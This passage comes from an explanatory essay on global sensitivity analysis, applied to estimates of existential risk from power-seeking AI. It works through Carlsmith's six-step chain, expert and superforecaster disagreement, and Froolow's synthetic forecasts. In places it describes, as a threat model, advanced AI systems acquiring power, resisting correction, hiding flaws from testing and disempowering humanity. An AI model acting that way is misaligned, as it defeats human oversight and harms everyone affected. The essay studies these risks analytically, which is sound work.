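Suppose a row of A has inputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, for a risk of 13.5%, and the same row of B has 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, for a risk of 4.2%. Replacing only A's opportunity value with B's gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.7%. This run differs from A's only in opportunity, so the gap between 13.5% and 2.7% must be due to opportunity, by itself or in combination with the other inputs. Half the average squared gap over all rows, divided by the variance of the risk, estimates the total index. The new run shares only opportunity with B's, so if such pairs of results tend to be high or low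 together, opportunity alone must be responsible. Their covariance over all rows, divided by the same variance, estimates the first-order index.

These formulas have several versions. By default, *sensobol* uses the Saltelli first-order estimator and Jansen's total estimator, which was just described. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) compared sampling designs on functions with known indices and found that the design with two starting tables did better than designs with more tables.

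Estimating the indices takes N × (k + 2) model runs for k inputs: N for each of the two tables and N for each swapped table. With N = 1,000, the three-input example needs 5,000 runs, and the random error in opportunity's first-order index is still roughly 0.05 to 0.1. With N = 100,000, the error falls below 0.01, and the half a million runs are almost instant for a chain of probabilities. Sobol′ recommends replacing the random draws with sequences that cover the input space more evenly, which usually gives the same accuracy with fewer runs.

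An analyst who already has a large Monte Carlo sample can estimate rough first-order indices from it without new runs. The analyst sorts the runs by opportunity, divides them into, say, 50 groups, and averages the risk in each group. The variance of the 50 averages divided by the variance of all the runs approximates opportunity's first-order index. Total indices are much harder to estimate this way, because the runs in each group would need to have roughly the same values for all the other inputs.

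### Morris screening

A model with dozens of inputs and slow runs needs something cheaper. Morris screening, which dates from 1991, identifies the inputs that hardly matter so that the analyst can fix them before doing anything more expensive. It has four steps:

1. Pick a random starting combination of inputs and run the model.
2. Move one input by a set fraction of its range, run the model again and record the change in the output. Dividing the change by the size of the step gives an "elementary effect".
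3. From there, move the next input, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat all this from several new random starts.

Each starting point requires one more run than there are inputs, and together the starting points give a small set of effects for each input. The average size of these effects, ignoring their signs, measures the input's importance. Their standard deviation shows whether the effect depends on the starting point, which happens if the input interacts with others or if its own effect is curved. The method can't distinguish interaction from curvature, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*.

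In a simple version of the three-input example, each input takes only two values, one standard deviation below its mean and one above. Capability is then 0.64 or 0.96, propensity 0.2 or 0.6, and opportunity 0 or 0.4. Raising capability from its low to its high value adds nothing to the risk if opportunity is 0. If opportunity is 0.4, it adds 2.6 percentage points when propensity is low and 7.7 when propensity is high. The average increase over the four possible settings of the other two inputs is 2.6 points for capability, 6.4 for propensity and 12.8 for opportunity. The standard deviations of the increases across those settings are 3.1, 6.7 and 7.0 points, large enough to show that all three inputs interact. An input with no effect on the risk would have an average and a standard deviation of zero.

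The choice of levels matters a lot. All three of these inputs could in principle be anywhere between 0 and 1, and if the analyst spaced the levels evenly over that interval, the three averages would be equal, the same tie that results from halving each factor in turn. Taking the levels from each input's distribution, for example at fixed percentiles, avoids this.

Francom and Nachtsheim applied the method to a ten-input model of metal strength. With four starts, or 44 runs, it picked out the same three leading inputs as a variance analysis with two million runs. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites work by Campolongo and colleagues in which screening measures also agreed well with total indices. For a 12-input model, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives at least 14,000 runs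 for variance indices and about a hundredth of that for screening.

If the modeller fixes capability, a minor input in the three-input example, at 0.8 in every run, the squared error is 6.3% of the variance of risk, which is exactly capability's total index. Sobol′ proved that no fixed value can give an error smaller than the total index. A value drawn at random has at least an even chance of keeping the error below three times the index.

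### How common one-at-a-time analysis still is

Morris screening moves one input at a time, but Saltelli and colleagues count it as a global method because it does so from many points in the input space. They criticize analyses that start only from the base values. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers, published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 fields, assuming that the most cited work in a field shows its common practice. The sensitivity analysis moved inputs one at a time in 34% of the papers, was global in 41%, and was unclear or absent in 25%. (The often-quoted figure of 42% matches a table in their preprint that leaves out the unclear cases.) One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, but only 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model.

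The review's title calls many published analyses "false", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The reviewers sorted papers by method and did not rerun the models, so nobody knows how many rankings would have changed. For an ordinary chain with wide ranges, a tornado diagram may well rank the inputs correctly, though the spread it shows is far too narrow.

The review found that researchers in medicine and economics often used a proper Monte Carlo simulation to assess uncertainty but then analyzed sensitivity one input at a time. This finding applies directly to AI risk models. The researchers already had the runs for a global analysis, and even a scatterplot of the output against each input would have been a start. Global analysis also tends to uncover programming errors, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that its makers never tried.

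### Emulators for slow models

For a model that takes a minute per run, 14,000 runs take almost ten days. The analyst can instead sample a metamodel, usually called an emulator when it replaces the model. In the metal-strength study, Francom and Nachtsheim fitted an emulator made of joined curve segments to 1,000 runs, and its indices matched those from two million direct runs. Direct sampling was more accurate than the emulator only with tens of thousands of runs. They see no need for an emulator if the model is quick, since the emulator's errors would carry over into the indices.

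The linear regression of the previous section is the simplest emulator. Three more flexible kinds are in common use.

*Gaussian processes* assume that similar inputs give similar outputs. Fitting estimates how quickly outputs become less alike as each input changes. The prediction at a new point is a weighted combination of the known runs, with nearby runs usually counting most. *Coupling material and mechanical design processes via computer model calibration* (2019) notes that, for a model without random noise, the emulator exactly reproduces the runs it was fitted to. The emulator also gives an error band that widens away from those runs. Francom and Nachtsheim expect Gaussian processes to do best with small samples, between 10 and 100 runs per input. For a 12-input model, that is 120 to 1,200 runs, or 2 to 20 hours at a minute each.

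Held-back runs can test the emulator's predictions, as they do for a regression, and also its error bands. About 95% of these runs should fall inside a 95% band. But a good overall score can hide errors near a threshold. Suppose the runs nearest to the jump in risk at a capability of 0.9 are at 0.85 and 0.95. The emulator will predict a smooth rise between them, and at 0.89 it may give a risk of several per cent where the model gives zero. The standard emulator also assumes the same smoothness everywhere, so its error bands are likely to be too wide where the risk is flat and too narrow around the jump.

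*Polynomial chaos*, which is unrelated to chaos theory, approximates the output by a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated under the inputs' distributions. The eight-term equation at the start of this section is such a sum, and it is exact because the model is a product. In general, the analyst sets a maximum degree and finds the coefficients by least squares. *Global sensitivity analysis with multifidelity Monte Carlo and polynomial chaos expansion* (2024) uses at least twice as many model runs as coefficients. Once the coefficients are known, the variance indices need no further sampling. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (2016), which credits the result to Sudret, shows that the indices are sums of squared coefficients, as in the example.

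The number of coefficients grows quickly. Three inputs and a maximum degree of three give 20 coefficients, which take 40 runs to estimate. A chain of six steps needs degree six to include the interaction among all of them, which gives 924 coefficients and takes at least 1,848 runs, so analysts often keep only the terms that seem to matter. *Efficient design of experiments for sensitivity analysis based on polynomial chaos expansions* (2017) notes that the polynomial's indices approximate the model's only if the polynomial is close to the model, so analysts again need held-back runs to check the fit.

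Polynomials are particularly bad at fitting jumps. For the threshold at 0.9, the best polynomial of degree five explains 83% of the variance, but it predicts risks of −0.8%, 3.6% and 28% at capabilities of 0.65, 0.85 and 1, where the correct values are 0%, 0% and 20%. Polynomials can also give absurd values outside the sampled range. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) replaces the fixed polynomials with functions that a neural network learns, to handle outputs that polynomials fit poorly.

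*Tree ensembles* handle thresholds much better. A regression tree splits the runs at a cut-off in one input, then splits each part again, and predicts a constant value within each final part. A single tree is crude, so the usual methods combine hundreds, either by averaging trees fitted to random subsets of the runs or by adding up small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. When each tree is fitted to a random subset, the runs left out can be used to test it. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest 100 to 1,000 runs per input for a Bayesian version, about ten times what a Gaussian process needs.

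A tree can place a cut at 0.9 and reproduce the jump almost exactly, if there are enough runs on both sides. Where the output changes smoothly, the tree approximates it with steps, and Francom and Nachtsheim warn that this makes trees especially poor at estimating how steeply the output changes. The more serious weakness for risk models is that an average of trees can never predict an output higher than the highest one in its runs. If the worst combination in the sample has a risk of 50%, the emulator will give at most 50% for a combination where the model would give 90%.

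For any emulator, an index is not very reliable if it is smaller than the share of variance the emulator leaves unexplained. In the metal-strength study, one input alone explained about 70% of the variance, and its largest interaction explained 6%. Most of the other interactions were smaller than the unexplained share, so there was no point in ranking them.

### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

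The indices so far require independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the total index, which is meant to include all interactions, can fall far below the first-order index, which excludes them. In the earlier sum of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, learning either input removes 95% of the variance, so each has a first-order index of 0.95. Once one is known, the other accounts for only the remaining 5%, so each has a total index of 0.05.

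Shapley effects avoid this problem by using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. If we learn the inputs one at a time, each new input explains some additional share of the variance. That share depends on the order in which we learn them, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. In the example, an input explains 95% of the variance if it comes first and 5% if it comes second, which averages to 50%. The effects always add up to 100%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes this as dividing the joint contribution of a group of inputs among its members, whether that contribution comes from correlation or interaction.

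When the inputs are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the three-input product, this gives 0.04 for capability, 0.24 for propensity and 0.72 for opportunity. Each value lies between that input's first-order and total indices. The shares add up to 1, which arguably makes them the easiest set of numbers to present to a non-specialist, but they don't show how much of each share is interaction.

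Shapley effects take more computation. The exact calculation needs the explained variance for every subset of the inputs, and twelve inputs have 4,096 subsets. Francom and Nachtsheim say that Shapley effects generally require either a great many model runs or an emulator, and that some software is still slow after the runs are done.

An input can have a large Shapley effect even if changing it would not affect the output. Suppose the output equals one input exactly, and a second input, which does not appear in the formula, has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Their Shapley effects are about 0.6 and 0.4. This is sensible for deciding what to measure, because measuring the second input would reveal a lot about the output, but money spent on changing that input would be wasted. Correlations between estimated probabilities of AI risk could easily be of this kind, so a large Shapley effect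 is not enough reason to intervene on an input.

### Aiming at the tail

Variance counts all movements in the output, including those between one low risk and another. A decision maker may only care whether the risk exceeds some limit, such as 10%. The simplest approach is to replace the output with a 1 if the risk is above the limit and a 0 if it is below, and compute the same indices for that. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) calls the results target indices. (This 1 or 0 records whether the computed probability is high. It isn't a simulated catastrophe, so no extra chance comes in.)

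The two-value version of the example is small enough to work out by hand. It keeps the same means and standard deviations, so the ordinary variance indices are unchanged. Of its eight equally likely combinations, the four with opportunity at 0 give zero risk, and the other four give risks of 5.1%, 7.7%, 15.4% and 23.0%. The table shows how the target indices change with the limit.

| Input | Limit 10%: first-order | Limit 10%: total | Limit 20%: first-order | Limit 20%: total |
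|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Propensity | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Opportunity | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Risk exceeds 10% whenever propensity and opportunity are both high, regardless of capability. Propensity and opportunity therefore matter equally for crossing this threshold, although opportunity dominated the variance of risk itself. Risk exceeds 20% only when all three inputs are high, so all three matter equally, and interactions make up 57% of the variance, up from 33% at the 10% threshold. The inputs tie exactly because each can take only two values, but the growing share of interactions is typical of products, where extreme results require several inputs to be extreme together.

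Conditional sensitivity analysis measures what makes the outcome worse once the limit has been passed. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) covers it alongside target sensitivity analysis. In the example, the two combinations above 10% have risks of 15.4% and 23.0%, and they differ only in capability. So capability doesn't affect whether risk passes 10%, but it fully determines how far past 10% the risk goes. A report that gave only one of these results would be badly misleading.

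The delta index also avoids relying on variance. It measures how much the output's whole distribution shifts, on average, when one input becomes known. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if the analyst takes the logarithm of the output, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between percentage points and ratios. In the metal-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim found that it changed the order of the second and third most important inputs. However, a delta of 0.3 is harder to interpret than "30% of the variance".

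Tail measures need many more runs, because only the runs beyond the limit are informative. If one run in 1,000 exceeds it, 10,000 runs contain about ten useful ones, and the indices will be mostly noise. A quick chain can be run ten million times. For slower models, *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) lists sampling methods from structural engineering that concentrate on failures. One of them, subset simulation, reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, for example risks above 2%, then 5%, then 10%.

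*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) estimates the indices using only the runs beyond the limit and the inputs' original distributions. In the two-value example, opportunity is high in half of all combinations but in every combination above 10%, so it matters. Capability is high in half of all combinations and in half of those above 10%, so it does not matter by itself. The method works well for first-order indices with any number of inputs, but for total indices only when there are few inputs.

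An emulator fitted to evenly spread runs is least reliable here, since only a handful of those runs may fall beyond the limit. A better plan is to fit a first emulator, use it to find input combinations where the risk is probably close to the limit, run the real model on those, and refit. The analyst should then check the error separately on held-back runs near and above the limit, and count how many the emulator puts on the wrong side.

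## Carlsmith's six steps and the spread of expert estimates

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone having intended it. The argument concerns systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they base those plans on a fairly accurate picture of what they would gain from having power over people.

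The underlying worry is that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective has a reason to acquire power and resist correction. Some philosophers doubt this and argue that the theorems offered in support of it do not establish it. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
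|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
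| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product of the six probabilities to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but didn't specify in the note announcing the change which probabilities he had revised.

### What the six numbers rest on

The 65% is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. He gives the second step 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs that people want AI to do. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those jobs instead.

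Step 3 has a lower probability because a system with flawed objectives must also meet a situation in which it would seek power. Developers can restrict the system's capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system actively hides them.

For step 4, Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to give some warning and developers to have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he also expects there to be many developers, some much less careful than others. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than permanent disempowerment, so he gives step 5 only 40%. He admits he has not thought very much about step 6.

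*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that announced the work, describes these views as rough and unstable. In the report, Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. He also got about 1% when he used low values for all six steps and about 40% when he used high values for all six. Drawing the inputs at random narrows that range, because independent draws are rarely all low or all high. He warns that it also misses some correlations.

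He lists three ways in which a long chain can mislead:

- People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so give later steps too low a probability.
- People may hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so that adding steps lowers the product. Four extra steps at 90% each would cut 5.1% to 3.4%, even if all four were practically bound to happen.
- The catastrophe could happen without all six steps, for example if somebody built the systems out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

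As a partial check on the second problem, he compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original figure, but by then he had long been thinking in six steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the argument differently. It treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, and adds a precondition that some AI systems know whether they are in training or deployment.

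The AI systems of 2026 are mostly relevant to the first two steps. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is evidence that such systems are feasible and that people want them. But setting both steps to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other four numbers would raise the estimate only to 9.9%, a little under double his original figure. The rest of the disagreement is about steps 3 to 6.

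Tests for deception and unwanted power-seeking in current systems give some evidence on step 3, although the systems tested may be much weaker than the ones it concerns. Incidents involving today's agents say something about step 4, but none has come anywhere near $1 trillion of damage. For steps 5 and 6 the evidence is still indirect. It may also be wrong to hold the later numbers fixed, since faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the objectives their makers intend. (A time-dependent version of the model, discussed in the next section, can include this.)

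### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked about a dozen people to review the report and supply their own numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the MTAIR project, includes their answers in an interactive version of the chain built with the modelling software Analytica. The reviewers' median total is 9.15%, but their estimates vary widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, put the total above 77%. A few reviewers have no total in the model because they were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown.

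In 2023, 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, answered the same questions. The table compares their median answers with Carlsmith's.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 1.5 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 0.4 |
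| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.4 |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the product of those probabilities is twice his. Their total is lower because of the last three steps, especially the fifth, where their estimate is one-eighth of his. A debate between them about when powerful AI will arrive, or even about how hard alignment is, would therefore miss most of their disagreement.

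Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. The two figures don't have to agree, because the median of a group's products generally isn't the product of its medians. The estimate also depends a lot on the exact question. The same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

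Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards the superforecasters'. He found their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much weight their track record deserved on such long-range questions.

### Froolow's synthetic forecasts

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recounts that a pseudonymous author called Froolow added uncertainty to each step of the chain and found that this lowered the estimated risk. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The contest asked about the risk once AGI exists, so he dropped Carlsmith's first step and the 2070 deadline. He also added a question about whether people would deliberately use AGI to cause extinction, to separate misuse from AI that nobody controls.

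His survey had 42 respondents, recruited from online communities with an interest in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. When he averaged the answers to each of the six questions and multiplied the averages, he got 18.7%. He then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humanity has found no sign of aliens:

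1. For each question, pick one respondent's answer at random. The six answers will usually come from several different people.
2. Multiply the six answers to get a "synthetic" forecast.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.

About half the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, while 7.6% were above 35% and about 5% were at 50% or more. His summary figure was 1.6%. He concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI is below 3%.

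His explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel in a product. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the result to 0.8%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. One low answer is therefore enough to make the forecast low, even if the other five are high.

That arithmetic is correct, but the summary figure of 1.6% is problematic. It is a *geometric mean of odds*, which is calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. The simple mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, six times as high.

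### Why the median falls while the mean stays put

Suppose an argument has only two steps, each with a probability of 50%, so the product is 25%. Now suppose nobody knows whether each step's probability is 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely and the steps independent. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25% ((1 + 9 + 9 + 81) ÷ 4).

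*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains this with a rearrangement of the definition of covariance:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean and cov(x, y) is the covariance of x and y, which is positive if they tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. If the steps are independent, the last term disappears, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the distributions are. Multiplying in the other steps one at a time gives the same result for all six.

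The median, unlike the mean, falls as the estimates for each step spread out. Moving a step from 50% down to 10% divides the product by five, but moving it up to 90% multiplies the product by only 1.8. With a wider spread, most combinations contain at least one low value, while a few very high products keep the mean unchanged.

The Analytica model replaces each of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, so that the values stay between 0 and 1. The user can widen all six distributions together. With no second-order uncertainty, the output is 5%. As the distributions widen, the output's median falls to about 0.75%, while its mean falls only slightly. The mean falls because the model holds each input's median fixed. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%, and four of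 Carlsmith's six inputs are above 50%. If the model held the input means fixed instead, the output's mean would not change.

As before, someone betting on the catastrophe needs only the mean. In the two-step example, if each of the four combinations is equally likely to be the true one, the catastrophe has a 25% chance of happening. A bettor who used the median or the geometric mean of odds (12.5%) would give the other side far too generous odds.

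The method worked for aliens because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were asking a different kind of question, namely how likely it is that we are alone. In a simple illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The chance that we are alone depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero, so uncertainty about the inputs raises it. Carlsmith's output is already a probability, so the mean is enough.

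### Testing the 1.6%

The identity applies to Froolow's survey because he drew the six answers independently. The simple mean of his synthetic forecasts should therefore match the product of the simple means for the six questions. In reply to a reader, he calculated that product as 9.74%. His simulations had given 9.65%, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the uncertainty he added did not lower the mean.

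Another reader checked the headline figure of 1.6% using only the high-risk forecasts. If 7.6% of the possibilities have a risk above 35%, they contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7 percentage points to the total probability, so the total can't be 1.6%, even if every other forecast is zero.

The order of the calculation also contributes a good deal to the drop from 18.7% to 1.6%. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds for both figures, getting 18.7% by averaging the survey answers to each question before multiplying, and 1.6% by averaging the synthetic forecasts built from the same survey afterwards. There are decent reasons to use this average when pooling several forecasters' estimates of a single event, and in some tests on past forecasts it has been more accurate than the simple mean. Those reasons don't apply to averaging across possibilities that differ in how dangerous they are.

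Extreme answers also have a large effect on the 1.6% figure. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, it rose to about 7%. He had also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because the odds of a certain event are infinite. Both choices are arbitrary, and funding decisions shouldn't rely heavily on a figure that more than quadruples after a modest trim.

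Froolow accepted in the discussion that the simple mean was defensible, and said that his real point was the shape of the distribution. He is right that a lot is lost in a single number. A funder with good evidence that the risk was below 3% might reasonably choose a different strategy from one who had learned that it was above 35%. But when Froolow says which world we probably live in, he treats the spread of opinions in a survey as if it were a probability distribution for the true level of risk, which it approximates only roughly.

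### What mixing people's answers does

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they can be multiplied even if the steps depend on each other. But correlation between errors in the estimates does matter. Someone who overestimates the probability of step 3 may well overestimate that of step 5 too, perhaps because they are too pessimistic about AI in general.

In the two-step example, suppose the two probabilities are always high together or low together. The products are then 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41%, which matches the identity's 25% plus a covariance of 16%. If one probability is always high when the other is low, the product is always 9%. The range of answers for each step is the same in all these cases, so the mean of the product depends heavily on how the two probabilities vary together, which can't be determined from the separate ranges.

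Drawing each step's answer from a random respondent sets the covariance to zero. One reader of Froolow's essay imagined an optimist who gives every step 10% and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. Their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives 64 equally likely combinations, with a mean of only 2.6%. In 62 of them, some steps get 10% and others get 99%, a view that neither person holds.

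The effect in the real survey was smaller but still substantial. Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers and compared the results with the synthetic forecasts.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Missing answers affect the comparison slightly, but mixing appears to remove about 7.6 percentage points, or over two fifths of the mean. Froolow had already calculated the correlations between pairs of questions and considered them too weak to worry about. But several weak positive correlations can add up over six steps, because the product is largest for the few people who give high answers to all six questions.

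Whether to keep the correlations depends on where they come from. Mixing removes a bias if some people are habitually gloomy or cheerful, but it discards real information if their answers are correlated because the steps share a cause, such as how easily humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves. A survey can't distinguish these cases, so anyone who reports such a calculation should probably give both means.

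The same problem affects how people read the Analytica model. It has an option that fits each input's distribution to the spread of the reviewers' answers and then draws the six inputs independently. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* interprets the resulting curve as a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%. The actual reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%. Part of the gap may come from which reviewers the user selects, but independent draws would produce a gap anyway, because they simulate experts whose opinion on each step is unrelated to their opinions on the others.

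### Which answer separates low forecasts from high ones

Froolow also used his simulations to look for the question whose answer would most help us judge the level of risk. He called forecasts below 3% "safe" and those above 35% "dangerous", and compared the answers that went into each group. The answers about the incentives to build powerful AI looked alike in both groups, so learning the truth about those incentives would do little to help us work out which group we are in. Many of the safe forecasts contained a low answer for the difficulty of alignment, but almost none of the dangerous ones did.

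Two questions separated the groups best. One was whether people would deliberately set AGI to destroy humanity, which does not involve uncontrolled AI. The other, the most informative question about uncontrolled AI, was whether a misaligned system that had begun to seek power could scale up until it disempowered humanity. A probability below about 50% on this step pointed strongly towards the safe group.

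Other evidence from the survey fits this result. The self-described experts put the chance that humans would fail to contain such a system at about three in four, while the other respondents gave roughly even odds. That difference accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' totals. The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith most about this step. Three comparisons involving different people thus find disagreement about containment, which is stronger support than the survey alone provides.

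The method is rough, though. Froolow judged the differences from graphs, and he warns that it is easy to misread them because safe forecasts are so much more common than dangerous ones. His essay isn't quite consistent either, since its conclusion names the ease of alignment as the best early sign, while its summary and analysis name containment. First-order and total indices would have ranked the questions by relative uncertainty, as for any product of independent inputs, so his result mostly reflects how widely the respondents disagreed about each step. (Scenario discovery, which a later section covers, is a more systematic way to find the conditions that separate good outcomes from bad.)

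When Froolow used only the experts' answers, or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, the share of forecasts below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. Merging the six steps into four also made extremely low forecasts rarer, since there were fewer chances to draw a low number. All these versions still multiply the probabilities of a series of steps that must all happen, so comparing them can't show whether every step is necessary.

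### Survival by default or catastrophe by default

Carlsmith's chain treats survival as the default, because humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the six steps fails. Soares argues for the opposite structure, in which catastrophe is the default and survival requires many things to go right. Another reviewer objected to Carlsmith's focus on how we might avoid a catastrophe, and thought it better to ask how we could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

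Under the second structure, uncertainty moves the median the other way. Suppose survival requires two safeguards to both work. If each has a 50% chance of working, the probability of survival is 25% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Now let each safeguard's probability be either 10% or 90%, as before. The probability of survival is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the probability of catastrophe is 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%. The median probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 91%, while the mean stays at 75%.

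An analyst who reported medians could therefore conclude that ignorance makes the world safer under one structure and more dangerous under the other. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls this paradox an illusion because the mean stays the same in both cases.

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates each of his steps as a negative sentence, so "it will become possible to build APS systems", at 65%, becomes "it won't be possible", at 35%. This rewording doesn't produce the reversal, because the probability of catastrophe is still the product of the six original numbers and more uncertainty still lowers its median. For the median to rise, the modeller has to claim that survival requires *all* of the conditions. That is a different claim about the world, and it can also give a very different mean.

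The disagreement is partly about how many chances humanity gets. Soares expects many organisations to work on AGI, any one of which could cause the catastrophe. He thinks lasting safety requires someone to build an aligned system and quickly use it to remove the danger from all the others. People who favour Carlsmith's structure reply that humanity has never had a complete plan for surviving earlier threats. The two sides in the Cold War avoided nuclear war despite deep hostility, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has similarly argued that humanity could get through the development of AI without a complete plan. If there are many ways to reduce the risk, and people respond to warnings as they come, a model that requires every condition on a list to hold will underestimate the probability of survival.

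Both structures can leave out important possibilities. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model pointed out that step 3 can be true while careful developers have well-aligned systems, which might help defend against badly aligned ones. Anyone estimating step 4 has to average over worlds with and without such defenders, with fast and slow progress, and with and without earlier warnings. The $1 trillion threshold also fits some scenarios poorly, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

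The participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but they preferred to keep it alongside pessimistic models rather than replace it with one that leaned equally far the other way. They also wanted to give more weight to general evidence, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. The Analytica model has a setting for this weight, and they suggested that general evidence should count as much as the chain itself.

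## How the order of events changes the estimate

Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that six things all happen by 2070, but it doesn't account for the order in which they and other events happen. Order matters because one event can prevent another. If researchers solve alignment in 2045, they prevent a catastrophe that uncontrolled AI would have caused in 2055. If a pandemic wipes out humanity first, AI can't do so later. Medical statisticians call these competing risks, since a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. Froolow, who made the synthetic forecasts, wrote a second essay on this problem and built a model in which AI catastrophe happens only if no competing outcome happens first.

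### How the race works

The model has three competing outcomes. *Uncontrolled AI catastrophe* follows Carlsmith's steps, except that the model treats the invention of advanced AI before 2070 as certain. *A solution to alignment* permanently eliminates the risk from uncontrolled AI. *Unrelated catastrophe* covers extinction from other causes, permanent totalitarian rule, and people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate everyone.

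Each step has a probability of happening and a time that it takes. One run of the model goes roughly like this:

1. Use the step probabilities to settle whether an AI catastrophe would happen if nothing prevented it.
2. Draw the times at random from the answers to Froolow's 2022 survey, and add them up to get a date for each outcome. (The risks of extinction and totalitarianism come from published estimates.)
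3. Compare the dates and record the outcome that comes first.

Suppose that in one run, the randomly drawn dates have AI invented in 2041, alignment solved in 2049, and the catastrophe due in 2055, 14 years after the invention. Alignment is solved before the catastrophe, so the run doesn't count as an AI catastrophe. Froolow repeated this thousands of times and counted how often each outcome came first.

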